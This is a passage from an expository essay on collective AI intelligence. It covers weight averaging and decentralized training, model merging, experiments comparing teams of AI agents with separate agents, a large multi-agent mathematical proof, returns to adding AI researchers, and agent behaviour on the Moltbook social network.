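| Average of A and B | half of each | 0 | half of each | 0 | 0 |

Both networks are right, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every company. McMahan and colleagues saw the same problem in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The average of two networks was worse than either when they had started from different random weights, but better than either when they had started from the same weights and trained on different examples. Networks that start from the same weights usually keep each unit in the same role, at least for a while.

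Even with a common start, averaging loses information about how strongly each contributor's data supports a particular value. Suppose a model has a single weight, $w$. Hospital A's error is $w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and Hospital B's is $9(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. If each hospital trains until it can't improve, the average weight is 5 and the total error is 250. Training on both sets of records together would give a weight of 9 and a total error of 90, because moving a given distance from the best weight adds nine times as much error for Hospital B as for Hospital A.

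Frequent averaging avoids this. If the hospitals averaged their weights after every tiny step, the result would be nearly the same as training on all the records together. But that requires far more communication, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

### Training one model over the internet

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years if contributors with ordinary home upload speeds shared their changes to the model after every step. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each contributor trains a full copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in their experiments, before sharing its changes. Epoch AI reports that this cuts communication by up to 500 times and makes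 the model only slightly worse.

The loss grows with the number of contributors. Going from one contributor to eight has about the same effect as cutting computing by a third. By simply extending this trend, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 contributors would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the most ambitious attempt to train a model this way with contributors who don't have to trust one another. Anyone with the right hardware could join or leave at any time. Each round had four steps:

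1. Each contributor trained a copy on an assigned portion of text for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes.
2. They uploaded a compressed version of their changes, containing only the largest 64 of every 4,096, and kept the rest to add to later rounds.
3. A program called the validator tested a sample of these uploads on small pieces of text to see whether each made the model's predictions better, and chose up to 20 contributors.
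4. Everyone downloaded the chosen changes, averaged them and applied the average to their own copy.

The exchange took only about 70 seconds per round. The validator's job is unusually easy, because anyone can check a change by measuring how well the model predicts some text. The validator also checked for copying. Training on assigned text should improve predictions on that text more than on other text, so contributors whose changes didn't show this pattern lost points. The system also limited the size of each contribution so that nobody could dominate the average.

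The finished model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. Jack Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

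Other projects have claimed larger models, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ |
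| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ |

By this measure, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest training run spread over the internet as of October 2026. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that his company stopped the run after about two days to save money, having shown that its system worked. The run used 48 rented processors in five American data centres. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a model with 107 billion parameters that it says it trained in July 2025, but it bases this claim on the number of parameters.

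Frontier models are still trained with far more computation. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. Companies may since have trained larger models without publishing the figures. The computation used in training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, so it would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because few networks could gather enough hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have carried out about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days, less than a twentieth of what Grok 4 needed.

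A small group also trained Covenant-72B. At least 70 contributors took part overall, but an average of only 17 took part in each round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which Cruz says cost about \$50 an hour to rent. Pluralis-8B came closer to a public effort. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it over 40 days. Each machine held only part of the model, so no single contributor had all of it.

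Most importantly for a collective intelligence, the contributors to both models supplied computing power rather than knowledge, since everyone trained on public web text that the organisers chose. A Covenant contributor who trained on better text of their own might have lost points. These projects show that strangers can build a model together, but a single company with the same processors and text would have ended up with much the same model.

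Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* used competition instead of averaging. Contributors trained the current best model further, and their version replaced it if it was clearly better at predicting text. Between June and August 2026, 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded. This process resembles the relay of problem solvers in Hong and Page's theorem. It avoids the problems of averaging, but about nine out of ten attempts added nothing to the final model.

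### Adding finished models together

All of these methods need contributors to coordinate during training. People can also merge finished models. Thousands of people have fine-tuned the same public models, which means they trained them further for their own purposes, such as writing legal documents or answering medical questions.

In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed a simple method they called task arithmetic. Subtracting the weights of the original model, $\theta_0$, from those of a fine-tuned model, $\theta_i$, gives the change that the fine-tuning made. Adding several such changes to the original gives one model with several skills:

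$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly the changes apply, and developers usually choose it by testing several values. Subtracting a change can remove a skill or behavior. For example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a model on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change from the original model to make it less toxic.

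Merging works best when the models have learned the same task. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging the weights of many fine-tuned versions of an image classifier could produce a better model than the best single version. Their most reliable method added a version to the average only if doing so improved the averaged model's accuracy on held-out images.

Weight changes for different tasks can interfere with each other. TIES-Merging, which Prateek Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, is designed to reduce this interference by handling each weight separately. Suppose four models have changed a weight by +6, +4, −3 and +0.1. A plain average gives about +1.8. TIES first discards the smallest changes, here the +0.1, as probably unimportant. It then picks the direction with the larger total, which is positive here because the positive changes add up to 10 and the negative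 ones to only 3. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction, which gives +5.

Merging still loses a lot of accuracy. The eight specialists that Yadav and colleagues merged, all based on a small image model, averaged about 90% on their own tasks. Task arithmetic produced one model that averaged about 70% on those tasks, and TIES did only a few points better. A single model trained on all eight tasks together came close to the specialists, so the weights had room for all eight skills, but adding up separate changes didn't combine them well.

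### Keeping the experts separate

Interference is less of a problem if each contributor's weights remain separate inside the larger model. A mixture-of-experts model contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router decides how much to use each one for every token:

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives that output, which is zero for most experts in a large model. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, so somebody needs access to all the data.

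FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, removes that requirement. Every contributor starts from the same public model and trains one new expert on their own data, alongside the public model's own expert, which doesn't change. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same fixed one, experts from different contributors are more likely to work together. Each contributor also supplies a short list of numbers that summarises their documents, and the router uses these to match tokens with experts. If a publisher later withdraws permission to use its articles, the developers can remove its expert.

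The institute tested this with seven collections of text, including news, program code and academic papers, which stood in for private data. On average, the combined model did 41% better than the public model across 31 tests, and about 10% better than earlier merging methods. The 41% gain is large partly because the public model had seen little of some of these kinds of text. The method is meant to fill such gaps. Its experts added knowledge that the shared model lacked, which the contributors to Covenant-72B did not do.

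The model grows with every contributor, so although seven experts are manageable, a million people couldn't each have their own. The contributors are also tied to the original public model. If somebody releases a better one, they all have to train their experts again to use it.

### Are large models social technologies?

If a language model merges millions of people's writing, thinking of it as a single mind may be misleading. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models belong with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, so people can use it without understanding the whole economy. Similarly, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier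 job applicants wrote and on the judgments of the people who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

On this view, merging contributions inside a model has already succeeded, but the result is closer to a very flexible library than to a general intelligence. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their ideas as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do this one day, but wrote in 2025 that existing systems were very far from it and that making large models bigger wouldn't change this. Farrell and Shalizi's follow-up, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), still calls it a category error to treat these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

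The description fits the first stage of training well, but it fits less well once developers use reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the weights change so that the better attempts become more likely. What the model learns then depends on which attempts work, and some of those may be solutions that nobody wrote down. Contributors can also share the work of generating attempts. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines did this for a single training run of a model called INTELLECT-2.

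A model also behaves less like a library when it runs as an agent. Cursor's agents wrote code, ran it, read the errors and changed their approach, which is at least a limited form of acting on a world and revising ideas about it. People did choose the goal and, for SQLite, wrote the manual and the tests, as Farrell and colleagues could point out. But employees also work towards goals that others set, and we don't usually conclude that they aren't intelligent.

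The source of a system's knowledge also doesn't determine what the system can do with it. Most of what any educated person knows came from other people. The chess models learned only from human games, and two of them still played better than everyone they had learned from. So a large model can be a social technology and still be more capable than its contributors, just as a market price can be more accurate than most traders' estimates.

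Farrell and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that a single model trained on everyone's writing tends to be most accurate in situations that are common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, so it may make culture more uniform. They suggest building groups of models with different perspectives that debate each other and look for gaps in human expertise.

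## What can a team of AI agents do that one agent cannot?

Most teams of AI agents are less varied than the groups of models Farrell and colleagues propose, because the agents are usually copies of one model. The copies have learned the same things and differ only in what they have tried and seen since starting work.

Even a team of identical agents can do better than one agent. More agents make more attempts, so one is more likely to succeed. They can also work at the same time and finish sooner. A team might also solve problems that one agent wouldn't solve no matter how many tries or hours it had.

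The gain from more attempts is easy to calculate. If one agent solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent agents solves it is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time reaches 65% with ten independent attempts, if a verifier can pick out the one that worked. Running $k$ agents separately and keeping the best result is called best-of-$k$. It is a demanding form of the best-member test because the separate agents get credit for whichever of them did best. But if each agent has no chance of succeeding, best-of-$k$ fails for any number of agents.

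Reports of impressive teams often combine the gains from working together with the gains from doing more work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Claude Research, an Anthropic system that scored 90% higher than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. The system also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so some of the gain probably came from doing more work. To isolate the effect of teamwork, researchers have to compare a team with separate agents that have the same resources.

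### Five agents and a shared log

Park and colleagues made this comparison. Their agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, and none was in charge. Each agent worked separately but could read and add to a shared log. Before starting, it claimed a numbered slot and declared an approach that no other agent had taken. It posted its results and failures as it went. The agents had instructions to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep some variation of their own, so that they wouldn't all end up with the same approach.

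One of the tests was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules, goal and controls by playing. Each game has between six and ten levels, and Park and colleagues counted a game as solved only if at least one agent cleared every level. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran 64 single agents and 20 teams of each size on each of 25 games.

| | Share of games solved by the best of the separate agents | Share solved by a communicating team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
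|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 agents | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The results behind these averages varied widely by game. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and most of their advantage came from two games, FT09 and LP85. In FT09, the success rate was 40% for five separate agents and 100% for the team. In LP85, all 64 single agents failed, but 65% of the teams succeeded.

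LP85 is the best evidence here that a team can do more than its members could separately. Single agents failed all 64 attempts at the game, but they might still be able to solve it occasionally. With a 4.6% success rate, they would fail 64 times in a row about one time in twenty. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of five separate agents would solve it is only about 21%, so luck is a poor explanation for the teams' 65%. Extra moves don't explain it either. Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves on LP85 and one other game, and it did worse than the team on both.

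A team of five agents used about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five separate agents. However, separate agents would need 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used to match its success rate. Separate agents were ahead until each had produced about 400,000 tokens, because teams put some of their early effort into coordination. When five agents had to share the number of moves normally allowed to one, they did worse than a single agent.

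The log seems to have helped most members, not only the best one. On ARC-AGI-3's official score, which also rewards solving levels in few moves, agents working alone averaged 3.8%. Members of a team of five averaged 8.9%, about the same as the best of five agents working alone.

These results concern only one model, Sonnet 4.6. Communication let it solve a game that it couldn't otherwise solve, but a better model would have solved the game without it. Park and colleagues mention that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3.

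Two other tests were closer to research. In one, agents wrote a program to pack polyominoes, which are shapes made of squares like the pieces in Tetris, into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 teams of three filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents and 89.4% for the best earlier result. The team's log shows where the improvement came from:

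1. One agent noticed that its method left enclosed gaps, and proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many occupied squares as possible. Its own program for this was slow and hardly improved the score.
2. Another agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code. It then made the program fast enough to try every orientation of every piece.
3. A third agent changed the rule so that touching the walls of the rectangle also counted.

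None of these steps was far beyond a single agent's ability. The best single agent also explored the idea of maximising contact, but it didn't get as far within the three hours allowed.

In the other test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, while the best program from four agents working separately was 3,160 bytes. The smallest program by a person that Park and colleagues could find was 2,461 bytes, though it's hard to know how many people have seriously tried to beat it.

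### Why sharing progress helps

Suppose that a task has three stages and that two agents would need the following numbers of hours for each.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A alone | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Agent B alone | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| A and B sharing progress | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

If the agents work separately, the task takes 11 hours, because one of them has to complete every stage. If each agent can continue from the other's latest success, the team needs only the shorter time at each stage. With $X_{ij}$ for the time that agent $i$ needs for stage $j$, Park and colleagues write the two totals as:

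$$T_{\text{best}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}$$

A team that shares its progress never takes longer than its fastest member would alone, and on a long task it can take much less time. Suppose a task has ten stages, each takes an agent an hour on average, and an agent is equally likely to finish a stage at any moment. If five agents work separately for five hours, the chance that at least one completes the task is about 15%, but they will almost certainly complete it if they all move on to the next stage as soon as one of them finishes the current one.

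This is the same kind of relay as in Hong and Page's theorem, and it has a similar weakness. If the five agents copy each other so closely that they amount to two independent searches, the chance of finishing on time falls to 54%. Park and colleagues present the model as an illustration rather than a description of real agents. It assumes that taking over another agent's progress takes no time, whereas real teams were slower than separate agents at first.

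The model also predicts when communication shouldn't help. If nobody can tell whether a stage is complete until the whole task is over, the task effectively has only one stage, and the two formulas give the same answer. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer, comes close to this. Agents can run some checks as they work, but these often cover only part of what the final grader tests. A single copy of Sonnet 4.6 solved 52.5% of the tasks. Two communicating agents solved 60.7%, and two separate agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either succeeded.

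Park and colleagues ran the team only twice on each task, so the small gap between 60.7% and 62.4% means little. The comparison also favours the separate agents, because they get credit if either of their two results is correct, while the team submits only one. Someone who had to choose between the two results without a grader would do worse than 62.4%. Still, communication clearly did not give the team a large advantage like the one seen on ARC-AGI-3.

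### One big team or many small ones?

If five communicating agents are better than five separate ones, would it be best to put every available agent into one team? *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents: all working separately, in one team of 100, or in ten separate teams of ten. In each case a verifier chose the best result.

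The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks. The tasks included writing fast code for graphics processors, formalising mathematics and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. Teammates shared a forum but had no assigned roles. Ten teams of ten beat 100 agents working separately on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks. The ten small teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two of them it did worse than the best of 100 separate agents.

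Their explanation treats each team as one draw from a range of possible scores. The best of several draws depends on the average score and on how widely the scores vary. If a budget of $B$ agents is divided into teams of $k$, the expected best score is roughly:

$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average score of a team of $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation (how much such teams' scores vary), and $B/k$ is the number of teams. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The square root is an approximation for large numbers of teams and is too high for small numbers, so the table uses the exact multipliers. The table shows one of the tasks, classifying the nodes of a network.

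| | Number of draws | Average score | Standard deviation | Multiplier | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 100 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 2.51 | 81.7 |
| 10 teams of ten | 10 | 79.0 | 8.5 | 1.54 | 92.1 |

The separate agents benefit more from luck because they get ten times as many draws and their scores vary more. But going from 10 draws to 100 raises the multiplier by only about 1, while working in a team raises the average score by 27 points. One team of 100 gets a single draw, so its multiplier is zero and it would need an average score above 92 to beat the ten small teams.

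The formula predicted a 12.7% gain from using small teams on this task, and the measured gain was 17%. It correctly predicted whether small teams or separate agents would do better on nine of the 12 tasks. It was wrong where scores didn't follow a bell curve. On a task about placing advertisements, many single agents failed completely, which increased the standard deviation. Because the formula equates a high standard deviation with a large chance of very good results, it predicted that separate agents would win easily, but the small teams did slightly better.

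On eight of the 12 tasks, a small team also scored higher than the best of the same number of agents working separately. On the network task, for example, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. Giving a single agent more time helped little. Agents that worked alone averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours, which is the same total agent time as one working for 12, scored 5.4 points more than a single agent.

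Teamwork can make up for a weaker model. At the same total price, the Qwen teams beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare them. The GPT agents started from a higher average, but their scores varied little, so running more of them separately helped little.

The results for large teams are less certain because Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. Even for teams of ten, they had only 10 or 11 runs per task, so the score for "the best of ten teams" comes from practically one set of ten. In the largest teams, the forum's index listed only the newest posts and those an agent hadn't read, so a better forum might have helped.

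On the three tasks shown in the comparison, teams with a manager, an agent that assigned the work and collected the reports, did worse than both ordinary teams and separate agents. Workers waited for the manager and could learn from each other only through it. Cursor's planners, by contrast, helped large numbers of agents to build a browser. The results may differ because a browser has many parts that somebody has to divide up, whereas all the agents in Wang's experiments were improving the same solution, so it mattered more that they could see each other's discoveries.

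### Where teams disappoint

Earlier research also found that the benefits depend heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues cite *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a 2025 paper by Yubin Kim and colleagues, as evidence that coordination can bring anything from large gains to large losses. According to Park and colleagues, that paper found larger gains on tasks that can be broken into parts, and smaller gains as the underlying model got better at the task. The second finding makes sense because a team can add little when one agent nearly always succeeds alone. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated their experiment with a stronger model, whose teams gained little on easy tasks and a lot on hard ones.

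Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how easily a team's results can look better than they are. Anthropic told 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and gave them a shared forum. The team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its discoveries were in parts of the code where the separate agents hadn't been told to look. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, so each method still found some that the other missed.

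Building something together is harder than looking for security flaws, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents create an online fantasy game in 12 hours, and every game was bad. Groups of older Claude models proposed hundreds of code changes, but many conflicted with each other and were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of its changes. Assigning the agents roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

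Identical agents also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents began work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another group asked to make something impressive, over half the agents chose one of the same two projects, although they could have talked to each other first. This is the agents' version of correlated errors, and it is why Park and colleagues made each agent declare a different approach at the start.

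A team can fail even when its members together have all the information they need. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that every member knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. These groups had the same problem as the pharmacist in the lung drug example, even though their members could explain what they knew.

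The newest figures on team size come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the card reports that going from one agent to ten improved results the most, and that adding more helped much less. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The extra 70 or 90 agents therefore mainly saved time in this test, whereas the shared log on LP85 seems to have extended what a small team could do.

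### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The largest known team to have produced an important result worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a \$1 million prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that a smooth flow can break down.

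An unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof. Patel (2026) reports in *Noam Brown* that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. Patel estimates that a person would need 4,000 years of full-time work to think that many tokens. A single agent working at the same speed would need about 100 years.

The proof appears to be correct. OpenAI published a version in Lean, the proof-checking language that the Equational Theories Project used. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians thought the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown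 University told NPR that the proof might help the field after "some serious re-writing".

It's less clear how much the agents worked out for themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had just solved three closely related problems with the help of a language model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI started after hearing rumours of an Anthropic effort and used the same broad approach as the two men, an approach Buckmaster said almost nobody else was working on. *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post from the day after the announcement, objects that OpenAI had given no information about how it obtained the result, and calls on the company to publish the agents' prompts and details of the training data. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the agents found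 the approach or started from it.

We also can't tell from this run how much the agents gained from working together, because OpenAI has no comparison with a smaller team. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that the company hadn't tested this because such runs are so expensive. Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He credits the model itself.

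Brown's opinion deserves some weight, since he would have reason to emphasise his own field's contribution, but his employer also sells models. A percentage is also a strange way to divide the credit if both were essential, the model to finish at all and the agents to finish within a few days. Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that a single agent would have found the proof eventually, in which case the 10,000 agents only made the work faster.

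Brown told Patel that running agents in parallel is less efficient than letting one think for longer, because no single agent has the whole context. Companies run them in parallel to avoid waiting three years for an answer. His argument assumes that one agent can keep making progress for years, but Wang's small agents had nearly stopped improving after six hours. If OpenAI's model also gets stuck when it works alone, a team might be the only practical way to get an answer, and the distinction between getting an answer sooner and getting one at all would matter much less.

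### How quickly do the returns fall?

Economists have studied a similar problem in human research. More researchers usually finish a project sooner, but they duplicate work and get in each other's way. A common way to represent this is to say that $N$ workers achieve as much as the following number of workers who never got in each other's way:

$$N^{\lambda}$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda) is called the "stepping on toes" parameter. Ten agents do ten times as much work as one if $\lambda$ is 1, but no more than one if it is 0.

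Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates $\lambda$ to be between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Ord notes that this closely matches economists' estimates for human teams. If the same values applied to the Navier–Stokes run, they would have the following consequences.

| $\lambda$ | 10,000 agents do the work of | Time one agent would need | Time 1,000 agents would need |
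|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1 year | 12 days |
| 0.6 | about 250 | 2.5 years | 15 days |
| 0.7 | about 630 | 6 years | 18 days |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 years | 37 days |

At 0.6, the run wasted more than 97% of the agents' effort, compared with a single agent that could keep working at full speed. But in less than four days, OpenAI got a result that would have taken that agent two and a half years. The table also makes Brown's guess about 1,000 agents seem reasonable, if waiting another week or two is acceptable.

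The calculation is only an illustration, because Ord's estimate is for a different model and nobody knows whether it holds for thousands of agents. The formula also treats every task as a quantity of work that one agent could eventually complete, so it can't represent a problem like LP85, where five agents did better than one agent with five times as many moves. That result would require a $\lambda$ above 1. But Park and colleagues chose LP85 for this test because teams had already done well on it.

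The value of $\lambda$ matters most for AI research. If AI agents can improve AI models, better models mean better or cheaper researchers, who can improve the models again. Whether this process speeds up or fades out depends partly on how much additional researchers contribute. The writer Ramez Naam argues that people who expect an explosion of progress assume too much. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume a larger effect in a 2026 paper. By Naam's account, they assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, as long as the software hasn't already become harder to improve.

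Small differences in this assumption become very large when the number of researchers grows. The right-hand column extends each assumption to a hundredfold increase.

| | Rate of progress with twice the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6 times | about 570 times |
| Eth and Davidson | 2 times | 100 times |
| $\lambda = 0.7$ | 1.6 times | 25 times |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.4 times | 10 times |

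Naam thinks even the last row may be too optimistic for hard problems. He says the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but doubts they will produce the conceptual breakthroughs he expects self-improving AI to need. He also says there is less experimental data than he would like.

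The Opus 5.5 results fit Naam's view, and so does the drop in scores when Wang's teams grew from 64 agents to 100. But these tests measure how a score on one task changes with team size, not how the output of a research field does. Scores often have a maximum, and on Wang's network task two teams of 50 both reached it, so the test couldn't have shown any benefit from more agents. A research field also doesn't have to put everybody on the same problem. A thousand agents working on a thousand separate questions interfere little with each other, and Naam himself says that returns can be proportional when jobs are independent.

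Chan and colleagues' figure implies that doubling the workforce would more than double its output, which needs an explanation. Sharing discoveries could have this effect, since it let Park and colleagues' teams match several times as many agents working separately. But those separate agents couldn't learn from each other, whereas human researchers already publish their results. Park and colleagues also suspect that returns may diminish beyond five agents, so their experiment is weak support for assuming increasing returns among thousands.

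AI research is also limited by the time and expensive processors needed to run experiments, however many agents are proposing them. Naam reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. A shortage of processors may explain this gap more than any failure of the agents to work together. Understanding AI reports that Brown doesn't expect agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but doesn't rule out a threefold increase.

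## Does a population of millions of agents become intelligent by itself?

OpenAI gave its 10,000 agents one theorem to prove. The agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have no common task or assigned roles. If intelligence emerges whenever enough agents talk to each other, it should emerge on Moltbook.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of communities, but it is meant for AI agents rather than people. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins when its owner adds Moltbook to OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on the owner's computer. The agent then downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. It reads the feed, may comment on a post or write one, and stops until the next round.

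The site became famous within days because its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion about crustaceans. Meta bought it in March. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the site had 2.92 million registered agents at the start of October, of which only 214,000 had a verified owner.

Most registered agents never post or comment. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from the site's first five months, all written by 181,585 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of the agents that posted or commented at least five times in the first 40 days had stopped before the period ended. The active population is therefore much smaller than "millions", though still far larger than any laboratory team.

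### The Superminds Test

Li and colleagues tested whether this population could do better than its best member. They created accounts that looked like ordinary agents, posted problems with known answers, and let the other agents respond. The test has three tiers, and each higher tier depends on abilities that the tier below it measures.

The top tier is joint reasoning. Its posts contained 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark covering many subjects. The middle tier is combining scattered information. One post asked how many points a girl named Ara scored in four years of basketball. A planted comment gave her games per year (40), and another gave her points per game (21). An agent that read the post and both comments only had to multiply 4, 40 and 21 to get 3,360. The bottom tier is simple replies. A post gave a number and a rule, such as counting up in twos, and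 each agent only had to reply with the next number.

| | Posts | Posts with a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | 4 questions had a comment with the right answer |
| Combining scattered information | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Simple replies | 50 | 15 (30%) | 6 of 17 replies were right |

At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the hard questions. A language model judged each discussion as a whole and found that 0.14% reached the right answer, a difference of one question. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which many of Moltbook's agents use, scored 7.0% and 15.7% when they answered alone.

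Almost all of this gap arises because 98.4% of the posts received no comment. On the 35 questions that did receive one, Moltbook's two scores were 11.4% (four right answers) and 8.6% (three), compared with 14.3% (five) for GPT-5.2 and 20.0% (seven) for Sonnet 4.6. Chance could easily explain differences this small. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same 35 questions for another part of the study, it got only three right.

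The comments are stronger evidence that the agents weren't reasoning together. About 77% were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise for an interesting question, and fewer than 4% contained correct reasoning. Li and colleagues also removed the explicit answers and gave the rest of each discussion to nine models as a hint. Three models did better with the hints, five did worse and one stayed the same.

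Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence, and that the main obstacle is sparse and shallow interaction rather than a lack of individual ability. Agents that tried to solve the basketball problems nearly always succeeded, which supports the second conclusion.

### Does silence show a lack of intelligence?

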